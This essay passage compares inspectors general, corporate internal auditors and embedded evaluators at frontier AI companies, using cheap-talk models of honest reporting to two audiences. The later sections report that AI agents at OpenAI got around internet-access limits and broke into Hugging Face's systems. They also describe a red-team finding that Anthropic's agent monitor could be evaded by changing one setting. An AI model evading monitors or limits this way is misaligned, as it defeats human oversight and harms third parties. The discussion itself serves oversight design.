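Any of these numbers can be negative. If v2 is negative, the speaker prefers that the first listener believe something false in state 2.

When the speaker talks privately to the first listener, telling the truth yields v1 in state 1 and v2 in state 2, and lying yields zero. Private honesty requires both v1 and v2 to be at least zero, because a speaker who would lie in state 2 says "state 1" in both states, and the listener learns nothing. Private honesty with the second listener likewise requires w1 and w2 to be at least zero.

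A public claim reaches both listeners, so the speaker's gains from the two are added together. Honesty in public requires v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

It follows that a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private will also be honest in public, since two numbers that are not negative cannot have a negative sum. A speaker who would deceive one listener in private may still be honest in public if the reason to tell the other the truth is stronger than the reason to deceive. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If the reason to deceive is stronger, the speaker will not be honest in public, even though honesty with one of the listeners was possible in private. They call this subversion.

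### An inspector general's report in the model

Let the agency head be the first listener and Congress the second. State 1 is a sound programme and state 2 a flawed one. An IG who reports truthfully that a programme is sound gains a little from each side, so v1 = w1 = 1. An IG who convinces the head that a programme is flawed gains more, because the head fixes it, so v2 = 2. Convincing Congress of the flaw leads to hearings, which make the agency less willing to give the IG records. The table shows the IG's gain from being truthful about a flawed programme when this loss of access is smaller (w2 = −1) and when it is larger (w2 = −3). The numbers are invented.

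| Cost of the hearings | Private memo to the head | Private briefing to Congress | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

When the hearings cost 1, the IG would mislead Congress in a private briefing but would publish an honest report, because a false report would also mislead the agency head and leave the programme unrepaired. Congress therefore learns something from the public report that it could not learn from a private briefing.

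When they cost 3, the IG would publicly call a flawed programme sound. Readers who understand this cannot trust a favourable report even when it is true, because the IG would publish one either way. A private memo to the head would still be honest. In this situation, Farrell and Gibbons expect the speaker to tell one listener the truth in private and leave the other uninformed.

The public report works only while the burden of the hearings is no greater than the value of the repair, which is 2 in this example. Congress can therefore get more honest reports by reducing the penalty an IG faces for honesty, for instance by protecting access to records, as it tried to do in 2016. It can also press agencies to act on recommendations, which raises v2. An agency can increase the penalty, as Percival in effect did when he warned that Cuffari might be acting in bad faith by telling Congress about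 the databases. But the department had already cut off much of Cuffari's access, so he had less to lose, and he wrote to Congress.

In the model, the 2016 duty to send Congress any recommendation for corrective action helps when hearings are a small burden. When they are a large burden, the duty eliminates the private memo in which the IG would have been honest. The IG then has a reason to warn the agency head orally, perhaps at one of their regular meetings.

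### Patsies and finks in the model

Funk's remark about patsies and finks fits a case that Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. Suppose the agency head rewards good news and resents bad news whatever the truth (v1 = 2, v2 = −1), while a hostile committee does the opposite (w1 = −1, w2 = 2). In private the IG would tell the head that every programme is sound and tell the committee that every programme is flawed, and neither should believe the IG. In a public report these temptations pull in opposite directions, and the IG earns 2 − 1 = 1 by telling the truth in either state, so the report is honest.

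This is the model's best argument for dual reporting, but the head and the committee still have to act when they hear nothing useful. The head may worry more about disrupting a sound programme, and the committee more about missing a flawed one. If so, the head leaves the programme alone while the committee investigates.

An IG now does better by publishing something vague than by reporting honestly. If the programme is sound, the head's reaction is worth 2 to the IG and the committee's mistaken reaction does the IG no harm. If it is flawed, the committee's reaction is worth 2 and the head's mistaken reaction does no harm. An honest report is worth 1 in either case. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who has two candidates for one promotion and tells neither who will get it, hoping to keep both at the firm. Some critics complained in 1998 that IGs buried their recommendations in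 their periodic reports, as one would expect if this incentive were at work. The duty to report to both sides does not remove the incentive, because an IG can fulfil that duty with a vague report.

Even when the numbers in the model favour honesty, they don't guarantee it. Every version also has an outcome in which listeners ignore the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything informative. An IG whom one party has dismissed as the other's agent may be close to that position.

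### What the model leaves out

Auditors work from samples, documents and interviews, and an agency can contest their findings in its reply. An IG who calls a flawed programme sound therefore runs some risk that the evidence will come out, a risk the speaker in the model does not face. The model fits audit findings badly, but it fits the choice of topic, emphasis and timing much better, because outsiders can seldom check whether a subject the IG left alone deserved an audit. Cuffari, for example, left five paragraphs about the Secret Service's texts out of a half-yearly report, which did not require him to write anything false.

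Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation. IGs deal with the same committees for years, and a committee that catches one hiding a problem will remember it. That prospect can keep an IG honest when a single encounter would not. Reputation can also discourage honesty, because the agency head will remember an unwelcome report.

In the model, the agency head and Congress act independently of each other. In practice, an agency head who fixes a problem before the hearing can make the hearing much less painful for everyone, including the IG. Several agencies in the 2014 interviews used early notice this way. This weakens the IG's reason to mislead, but only if the head learns of the problem before Congress does.

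Few programmes are simply sound or flawed. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three states a speaker may credibly reveal one and blur the other two. An IG might, for example, reveal when a programme is in serious trouble but not distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, analysed a version with three types of speaker and found cases in which the speaker can convey information in private but cannot make any credible public statement. The result that private honesty carries over to public reports therefore depends partly on the model's simplicity.

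In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested a game of this kind in a laboratory. Participants conveyed more information in games where theory allows an honest outcome than in games where it allows only uninformative messages, and adding another audience changed communication between the speaker and a listener. This supports the idea that people adjust what they say depending on who else is listening. But a laboratory subject has much less at stake than an IG whom the president can dismiss.

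### Measuring independence by output

Statisticians have mostly looked for political influence in what OIGs produce. Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, distinguish the independence IGs have by law from the independence they have in practice. They ask whether Congress can design an office that resists control by elected officials, whereas earlier research on agencies with political superiors had mostly asked whether elected officials could control them.

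They counted the audits completed and investigations closed in the half-yearly reports of 54 OIGs from April 2005 to September 2015, 21 reports from each office. They then tested whether these counts changed with the majority party in Congress, the president and the agency's leadership, and whether it mattered who appointed the IG. If an office were fully insulated, its output should not depend on who held power.

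IGs appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate were more productive than those appointed by agency heads. Output also varied by president and by how close the office was to the president. Audits and investigations followed different patterns, which Kempf and Cabrera take as a sign that audits have an implicitly political side. They found no evidence that a president, Congress or an agency head directed an IG's work.

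The result on presidents is hard to interpret because the period covers only George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Any difference between them includes the effects of everything else that changed between their presidencies, such as the size of agencies' budgets and the programmes that IGs had to audit. Counting audits also doesn't measure what they left out.

Hudak and Wallack divided the money each OIG recovered in a year by its budget, for 2004 to 2014, and compared the result with the number and share of political appointees in the agency. The Social Security Administration's OIG recovered about $40 for each dollar of its budget, and Homeland Security's recovered 80 cents. Offices in agencies with more appointees tended to recover less, and the link was strongest for appointees who need Senate confirmation. Hudak and Wallack concluded that appointees obstruct IGs.

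Their evidence for obstruction is weak. When they divided the offices by size, the correlations ran from about −0.04 to −0.40, and even the strongest would account for only about a sixth of the variation. Social Security has few political appointees and pays out benefits that investigators can recover, while the State Department has many appointees and conducts diplomacy, which offers less to recover. Differences like these could produce the pattern without any obstruction. The tax IG's office also had almost no appointees, yet it recovered only $1.80 per dollar.

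The link between recoveries and the ratio of appointees to career managers was more than twice as strong among OIGs that were small relative to their agencies as among better-staffed ones. For Senate-confirmed appointees, it was more than four times as strong. This fits the idea that a well-staffed office can work around an uncooperative official, although small offices may differ from large ones in other ways.

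If the idea is right, recent cuts should have made IGs easier to obstruct. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that three cabinet departments' OIGs have lost at least a quarter of their staff since December 2024. Cabinet OIGs also took twice as long as before, on average, to release their reports for the second half of fiscal 2025. The reports were due during a long government shutdown in autumn 2025, which may explain much of the delay.

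### Whether Congress favours inspectors general for party reasons

Kinnard studied Congress, the other principal. If members use IGs against opponents, we would expect them to give OIGs more money, orders and hearing time when the other party holds the presidency, and to concentrate on agencies whose leanings they dislike. If they mainly want programmes to work, we would expect them to focus where there are signs of waste.

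Party had no consistent effect on OIG budgets from 2006 to 2023. Opposition control of more chambers made no detectable difference overall, and the clearest predictor of an OIG's budget was the size of its agency's budget. In one result that did fit the partisan account, opposition chambers were relatively generous to the OIGs of cabinet departments with many political appointees.

Kinnard then read the House and Senate appropriations committees' reports from 2005 to 2024 and counted their instructions to IGs to audit something and report back. Whether the president's opponents controlled a chamber again made no detectable difference to the number. Each chamber gave an IG roughly one more instruction a year for every four entries the agency had on GAO's High Risk List, which names programmes vulnerable to waste and fraud. IGs at agencies with many political appointees also received more instructions,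 whichever party controlled the chamber.

Hearings were different. The main House and Senate oversight committees invited OIG witnesses 461 times between 2005 and 2022, or about 13 times a year each. A committee issued 5.3 more invitations a year under Republican control than under Democratic control. The main analysis found no effect of control by the party opposing the president, though a separate analysis of individual hearings suggested one. Republicans may value IGs more because they want lower spending, or they may want to please voters who distrust government. Kinnard considers both explanations and calls the results noisy.

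Kinnard suggests that Congress does not use budgets or instructions to steer IGs because they are useful only while the public trusts them. A party that openly steered their work would "poison the well" for its own later use of the findings. Members can let auditors choose subjects on the merits and still decide which reports to publicize.

But the study misses the kind of influence that caused the trouble over the IRS audit. Kinnard's data include the instructions that appropriations committees publish, but not a chairman's conversation with an OIG about scope. Kinnard cites a report in which IGs estimated that 60 to 80 percent or more of their oversight work comes from Congress's mandates and requests, so party interest could influence a lot of work outside the published instructions. The data also end before January 2025, and until then IGs could expect a new president to leave most of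 them in place.

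## Corporate internal auditors with two reporting lines

Researchers cannot randomly assign IGs to answer to an agency head or to Congress, so studies of IGs' output cannot separate the effect of whom they answer to from other influences. Accounting researchers can come closer to isolating this effect with corporate internal auditors. They give practising auditors the same hypothetical case, tell some that they report to management and others to the board, and compare their ratings.

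A company's internal audit unit checks the company's controls. The unit's head, the chief audit executive, usually reports to the board of directors on substantive matters such as the audit plan and findings, and to a senior manager on administrative matters such as expenses and staffing procedures. Reporting to the board goes mostly through its audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors.

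### What the profession's rules require

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) came into force in January 2025. The Institute is the auditors' professional body and cannot give orders to a board. It sets out what the board and senior managers need to do as "essential conditions", and a chief audit executive whose company is not organised to allow independence must put the shortcomings on record. The main rules on the two lines are these:

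- The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and approves the unit's charter, plan and budget.
- The board meets the chief audit executive without managers present. The Institute recommends doing so at least once a year and preferably every quarter.
- The chief audit executive confirms to the board every year that the unit is independent, and reports any incident that may have impaired its independence.
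- If a disagreement with senior managers over scope or findings could affect the unit's work, the chief audit executive must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to step in.

The Institute recommends that the chief audit executive report administratively to the chief executive. As an example of a conflict of interest, it describes a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury, which that officer runs. Congress's auditors found much the same arrangement in most of the federal agencies they reviewed in 1970.

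The rules also require an auditor who thinks that managers have accepted too much risk to talk first to the manager responsible and then to senior management. If that fails, the auditor must take the matter to the board, which decides what to do. An IG can escalate in a similar way with a seven-day letter, but has discretion over when a problem is serious enough.

The chief audit executive must coordinate with senior management on the audit unit's communications with the board, and should normally tell senior managers about private talks with directors unless the talks concerned misconduct by one of those managers. OIGs that show a report to the agency before Congress sees it follow the same order by custom.

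An internal auditing rule is relevant to the complaint that D'Esposito signed a directive with the department he audits. When a chief audit executive temporarily takes on duties outside auditing, an independent third party must check that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. Under such a rule, someone outside D'Esposito's office would have had to review the freeze on unemployment money.

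Practice falls well short of the rules, or did a decade ago. The Journal of Accountancy reported on a survey of 494 North American chief audit executives in which more than half said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49 percent said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area. Some were told they would be fired, and others took cuts to their budget or staff as a hint.

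### Do auditors tell the board more than they tell managers?

Most people would expect an auditor who reports to the board to be franker than one who reports to the managers under audit. In *The effects of internal audit structure on perceived financial statement fraud prevention*, James surveyed bank lending officers, who thought that audit departments reporting to senior management gave less protection against fraudulent financial statements than those reporting only to the audit committee.

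Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, tested what auditors do, rather than relying on impressions like those of the lending officers. They had 172 experienced internal auditors assess fraud risk in cases where the true level of risk varied, and report either to management or directly to the audit committee. Those who reported to the committee gave lower ratings. They felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and Norman, Rose and Rose attribute the lower ratings to that feeling.

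The researchers also had auditors break the fraud risk into components and rate each separately, a technique meant to improve external auditors' judgments. It did not bring the expected benefits, so a more structured form does not appear to solve the problem.

An auditor can be less honest with an overseer who is more likely to act. Suppose an auditor values giving an honest rating at 1 but suffers a harm of 2 if the overseer acts on it, perhaps because the managers it embarrasses find out who gave it. If a manager acts on a high rating 30 percent of the time and an audit committee 80 percent of the time, the expected harm from an honest high rating is 0.6 with the manager and 1.6 with the committee. The auditor would therefore give that rating to the manager but not to the committee.

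| Overseer | Chance of action | Auditor's gain from an honest high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Audit committee | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 |

The auditor tells the manager the truth and plays the risk down to the committee. The numbers are invented, and the harm could come from the committee, but the example suggests reducing the harm rather than weakening the committee. A weaker committee would restore honest reporting but be useless. Cutting the harm from 2 to 1 raises the gain from an honest report to the committee to 0.2, and the committee keeps its power to act.

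Directors can also discourage bad news without threatening anyone. In *When Audit Committees Want to Hear No Evil From Internal Audit*, Chambers (2020) recalls that Cynthia Cooper, whose audit team helped uncover the accounting fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, had trouble getting a meeting with the audit committee because its chairman kept putting her off.

### Later experiments

The closest follow-up, *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018), partly agrees with Norman's result. The researchers recruited 79 experienced internal auditors from the gaming industry. Each read a case in which management and the audit committee wanted different things from a major investment, rated the business risks, and recommended for or against it. The researchers varied the reporting line and whether the company used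 internal audit as a "management training ground", where people spend a few years before moving into a management job.

In companies with a training ground, where the auditors' next job depended on managers, auditors who reported to senior management gave risk ratings closer to what management wanted than auditors who reported to the committee did. In companies without one, the reporting line made no significant difference.

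Auditors in a department used as a training ground gave the investment more favourable recommendations, as management wished. But auditors also gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, which the researchers had not predicted. The risk ratings therefore did not repeat the 2010 finding, although the recommendations were in the same direction. The tasks also differed, because advising on an investment does not involve accusing anyone of fraud.

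Hoos and his co-authors also describe a 2013 experiment by the same three researchers who ran the 2010 study. Auditors were less objective if they expected a senior management post or if their audit committee had more power. In that experiment, power meant a say over the auditors' promotions, which is a more direct reason to please the committee than fear of what it might do with a finding.

Some results do not fit this pattern. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, asked experienced auditors in the United States and India to rate fraud and control risks. Some reported to the audit committee's chair and others to the chief financial officer. Career auditors and those passing through on the way to management gave comparable ratings, whichever reporting line they had. In an earlier doctoral experiment, auditors rated control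 risks higher when their chief reported mainly to the committee's chair, the reverse of the 2010 result. The effect on fraud ratings was only marginal.

The two findings may be compatible because "reporting to the committee" covers two arrangements. In the 2010 experiment, the auditors faced the committee with their own ratings. In the doctoral experiment, the chief had the relationship with the committee, which may have protected the staff. Nobody seems to have tested the two arrangements side by side, so this is a guess.

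The evidence undermines the assumption that a reporting line to the board by itself makes auditors more honest, but it does not establish that such a line makes them less honest. All of these experiments used invented cases in which nobody could lose a job, so a real threat might have a larger or smaller effect.

### How the chief audit executive and the committee steer the work

Most auditors learn from their chief what the two masters want. Hoos, Kochetova-Kozloski and d'Arcy (2013), in *'Serving Two Masters' and the Chief Audit Executive's Communication*, an early version of a paper published in 2015, gave auditors a message from a chief audit executive that stressed either cutting costs or keeping controls effective. Every participant then worked on tasks of low, medium and high ambiguity. The message influenced their judgments most when the task was ambiguous, leading them to remove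 significantly more controls and design less effective processes.

When a case is ambiguous, several answers are defensible, so the auditor can follow the chief's preference without feeling dishonest. Something similar could happen in an OIG whose head announces support for the administration's priorities. Turner worries that an IG's politics make staff reluctant to write certain things. That worry would then apply mainly to judgment calls, such as how prominently to report a problem, and less to whether a payment was legal.

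The two reporting lines also influence what the unit works on. Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) surveyed the heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies and found that units spent more of their budget on checking internal controls when the audit committee had more control over them relative to management. This is only an association, since a board that worries about controls may both supervise its auditors closely and ask for that kind of work. In the same survey, 65 percent of the companies used internal audit as a training ground, so the career incentive is common.

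Internal auditors seem to find it difficult to criticize the leadership, whoever they report to. In the experiment in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), they were less likely to call a poor "tone at the top" a material weakness, the most serious class of control failure, than a fault in a particular process. They may be reluctant to accuse senior people, though a bad tone is also harder to document. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Ethics and Pressure* describes ethics audits as relatively rare, so auditors do not often look for a bad tone.

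In *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009) surveyed 117 certified internal auditors using an experimental case. Heavy involvement in running the company's risk management seemed to make auditors less willing to report a breakdown in it to the audit committee, and a strong relationship with the committee made no difference. This supports Greenblatt's objection to IGs who help to carry out the policies they audit. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) found that internal audit monitored financial reporting effectively only when the unit was both independent and competent.

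### Banks, where an outside examiner can read the audit file

Besides the two parties that a bank's internal auditors report to, federal examiners also read their work when judging whether the bank is sound. A joint policy statement that the federal banking agencies issued in 2003 gives examiners full and timely access to internal audit's staff, workpapers, plans and reports. If the bank delays, the examiners may widen the examination, and the agencies may take action against the bank.

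Examiners cannot dismiss the auditors or set their audit plan. But an examiner who reads about a weakness can make the bank fix it, and the agency can fine the bank or restrict its business. By the reasoning of the 2010 experiment, auditors might soften what they put in writing, or settle a problem by telephone and leave no report.

Bank examiners could also make internal auditors more candid. Examiners do their own testing, so an auditor who leaves out a weakness risks having them find it. They also rely more on an audit unit they trust, which means less examination for the bank. The experiments on reporting lines compared management with the audit committee and did not include a regulator, so they don't show which effect is stronger. There is little direct evidence on bank auditors' candour.

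A law Congress passed in 2006 lets a bank give its regulator a legally privileged document without losing the privilege against anyone else, such as shareholders who sue. This makes it safer for the bank to hand over a candid document, but does not help an auditor who worries about how the regulator will react.

The one experimental result on outside readers is encouraging. In the doctoral experiment, auditors rated fraud risk higher when they expected their unit to issue a public report giving assurance about the company's controls than when they expected no public report. Expecting a public report that only described the unit's activities did not raise their ratings. People may be more careful when they have to vouch for a conclusion in public than when they only list what they did. An IG's audit report resembles the assurance report, and much of a half-yearly report resembles the description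 of activities.

### What carries over to inspectors general

The closest parallel between internal auditors and IGs is the fear of consequences. IGs who avoided the seven-day letter expected the agency to stop taking them seriously if they sent one, much as the auditors in the 2010 experiment expected personal trouble from a high rating. The two groups also share a career incentive. Edwards, who edited or delayed reports at Homeland Security while seeking the permanent post there, was in the position of an auditor whose next job depends on managers. The experiments did not test moves in the other direction, such as Mason's from the secretary's staff to his department's OIG.

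A company's board can dismiss both the managers an auditor reports on and the auditor. The chief audit executive's two bosses are therefore not equals, and a dispute that reaches the board ends there. Congress, by contrast, can remove an agency head only by impeachment. It can hold hearings, cut budgets and embarrass people, but the president decides who stays. Even after Trump dismissed Noem, the department announced no agreement on the databases that Cuffari had complained to Congress about.

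An audit committee can harm the career of an auditor who brings unwelcome news, whereas Congress can hardly harm an IG's career directly, except through the budget. As Atkinson found, the IG has more to fear from the president's reaction to what Congress does with the information. A board can simply decide to strengthen the audit committee's protection of its auditors. Congress wrote notice rules to protect IGs, but these did not restore the jobs of the IGs fired in 2025.

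Boards also hear bad news in private, and directors and managers usually both want the company to do well. A congressional committee may be run by the agency head's opponents and can publish what it learns the same day. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises public-sector auditors not to take direction from elected officials without first consulting the board and senior management, unless those officials directly oversee the audit unit. An IG who followed this advice for every request from a member of Congress might calm an agency head who suspects secret dealings, but would also tell the agency which of its records Congress is about to ask for.

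## Audit units in AI companies that also answer to an outside body

In most industries, unlike banking, a company's internal auditors write only for its managers and directors. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have had outside reviewers for some years, but those reviewers saw little of the companies themselves. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Such tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the company's safeguards work or its staff follow its safety rules.

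In 2026 two of these companies began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. These evaluators face some of the same difficulties as an IG because they need the company's cooperation and may publish findings that others can use against it.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws, which was that the monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing a single setting hid an agent from it.

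The second assessment followed an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got around limits on their internet access during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. The researchers published their findings in August.

OpenAI controlled how much the investigators could examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site. It later agreed to two more visits, for six days in all, so they could clear up questions and address weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The three investigators could not read all the material, so they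 left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in the report that such agents have much worse judgment than human researchers, and one of them later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

Horowitz's staff, by comparison, had 17 months for the Clinton email review. Readers of METR's report have to trust that OpenAI supplied everything relevant. METR did tell them about the limits of its access, whereas George disclosed the main limit of his Tea Party audit only in a footnote.

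### Pledges, an accord and a state law

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

On 29 September both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

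From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire its own third-party auditor every year to check whether it has met the law's safety requirements. One requirement is to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

### What the evaluators agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement first. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly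 defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the withheld text.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR appears to have gained from negotiating. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier will see more and can publish without approval.

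The consulting company Accenture is also an evaluator. Anthropic will pay it directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture can probably meet that test and still have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

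On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose terms differ: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of whether its models deceive people or cheat. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its findings unredacted.
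- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another condition: Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
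- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. This is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Goodfire will use its tools for studying the inside of models to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved, and that it expects its relationships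 with assessors to deepen.

thezvi, a blogger, thought it good that OpenAI had done this much without anyone forcing it to. But he noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI can reasonably begin with short trials, but Altman had promised more.

### The case for an internal audit unit

All these evaluators work for outside organisations. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers also need their own audit unit. He uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, specialists in areas such as security advise and challenge those teams, and internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board.

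Schuett expects an internal audit unit to have three benefits. It could discover that a safety practice does not work. It could give directors a more accurate view of the risks than they get from managers, who have reasons to sound confident. Employees could also take concerns to it without going outside the company. He acknowledges that the unit would slow things down, that senior managers could capture it, and that its quality would depend on its staff.

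Schuett notes that some researchers use "internal audit" more loosely and count any auditor under contract to the company as internal, which would include METR. Their definition makes some sense, because an outside auditor who depends on the company's consent is less independent of it. But METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, while Schuett's unit would report to the board.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what an internal audit unit should check besides individual models, how much technical information it needs, how often it should audit, and who should do the work when the company wants both secrecy and independence. It also argues that such units would help companies meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess large-scale risks.

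An internal audit unit of this kind would not have an IG's duty to an outside body. The embedded evaluators that Charnock and colleagues recommend would come closer. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, much as an IG does. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response. The evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and to the government if that failed.

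### How far the comparison with inspectors general holds

In a company, the head of internal audit would correspond to the IG, and the chief executive to the agency head. The comparison works fairly well, since both auditors depend on someone whose organisation they may embarrass. The main difference is that a company has a board, which can settle a quarrel between the auditor and the chief executive.

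A regulator is an imperfect match for Congress. It can impose penalties, which gives auditors more reason to play down bad news, if the experiments on corporate reporting lines are any guide. It also gives a company one set of instructions, whereas members of Congress from opposing parties may ask an IG for contradictory things. A company auditor should therefore face fewer partisan requests than an IG, but politics can still play a part. For example, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected official. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

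Outside evaluators resemble Congress even less, since they cannot issue subpoenas, set budgets or pass laws. METR's team at Anthropic is more like an IG's office, because it works inside the organisation, needs its cooperation and reports to people outside. It reports to the general public, including rivals, journalists and anyone suing the company. Mother Jones, which criticised OpenAI's terms, disclosed that its owner has sued OpenAI. The terms it criticised are real, but OpenAI may distrust such critics much as agency heads distrust the opposition party.

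METR also works inside two competing companies, and each could worry that METR will treat the other more gently or let its secrets slip. This is the "patsies and finks" problem with two companies in place of an agency and Congress. It will grow if a few small groups assess the whole industry.

An IG has a statutory right to records. Agencies still refuse records at times, but the IG can then cite the law and ask Congress to enforce it. Evaluators mostly rely on a contract. If OpenAI refuses Transluce a document, Transluce can appeal to the safety committee and tell the public about the refusal. Its position is much like an IG's, but without a statutory right to the document.

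A company that admitted evaluators voluntarily can also stop admitting them, just as a secretary of agriculture could abolish his department's first IG. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has the same weakness, however good its present terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners working permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away.

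### A safeguard that was off for three weeks

Suppose an AI company has told the public and a regulator that a monitor checks everything its internal agents do. An engineer turns the monitor off for maintenance on 1 March and forgets to turn it back on. On 22 March a colleague mentions to the audit unit that there have been no alerts for a while. The auditors find that the monitor has been off for three weeks.

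If the auditors tell only management, staff can restart the monitor that afternoon and search the agents' logs for anything that went wrong. The colleague has risked little by speaking up, so others may speak up too. But the company's public statement was false for 21 days, and managers decide whether anyone outside will learn of it. If the search turns up nothing, they can easily persuade themselves that the matter is closed. If a former employee or a lawsuit later reveals the false statement, outsiders will doubt the company's other assurances, and also the audit unit's, because the unit knew about it. Cuffari was in a similar position over the Secret Service's missing texts.

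A rule could instead require the company to send the finding to the regulator after 14 days, on 5 April, with management's reply attached. The company would have time to restart the monitor before outsiders hear of the gap, and to correct the auditors if, for example, a second monitor had covered the same agents. But managers could also use the two weeks to press the auditors to soften the text or to work out who had talked to them. A fixed date limits the pressure, and it works best if managers can add comments but cannot edit the finding. Two weeks is too long if staff cannot restart the monitor or if the company is about to repeat the false claim, and in those cases the auditors should tell the regulator at once.

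Under the third arrangement, both hear on 22 March. The regulator can ask for the logs before anyone can tidy them. But the auditors' first account may contain mistakes, and it may describe a gap that is still open, which would help an attacker if the account leaked. The colleague may also hesitate to mention the silence if a casual remark could reach the regulator the same day.

| | Management alone | Regulator after 14 days, with a reply | Both at once |
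|---|---|---|---|
| Staff candour | High, until staff see that nothing follows | Fairly high, if auditors protect their sources | Lowest |
| Regulator learns | Perhaps never | 5 April | 22 March |
| Outside trust | Low once a hidden lapse comes out | Good, if managers cannot edit the finding | Highest, unless early reports prove wrong |
| Scope for misuse | The company can go on advertising the safeguard | Managers can press the auditors | Rivals, litigants or attackers can exploit a leak |

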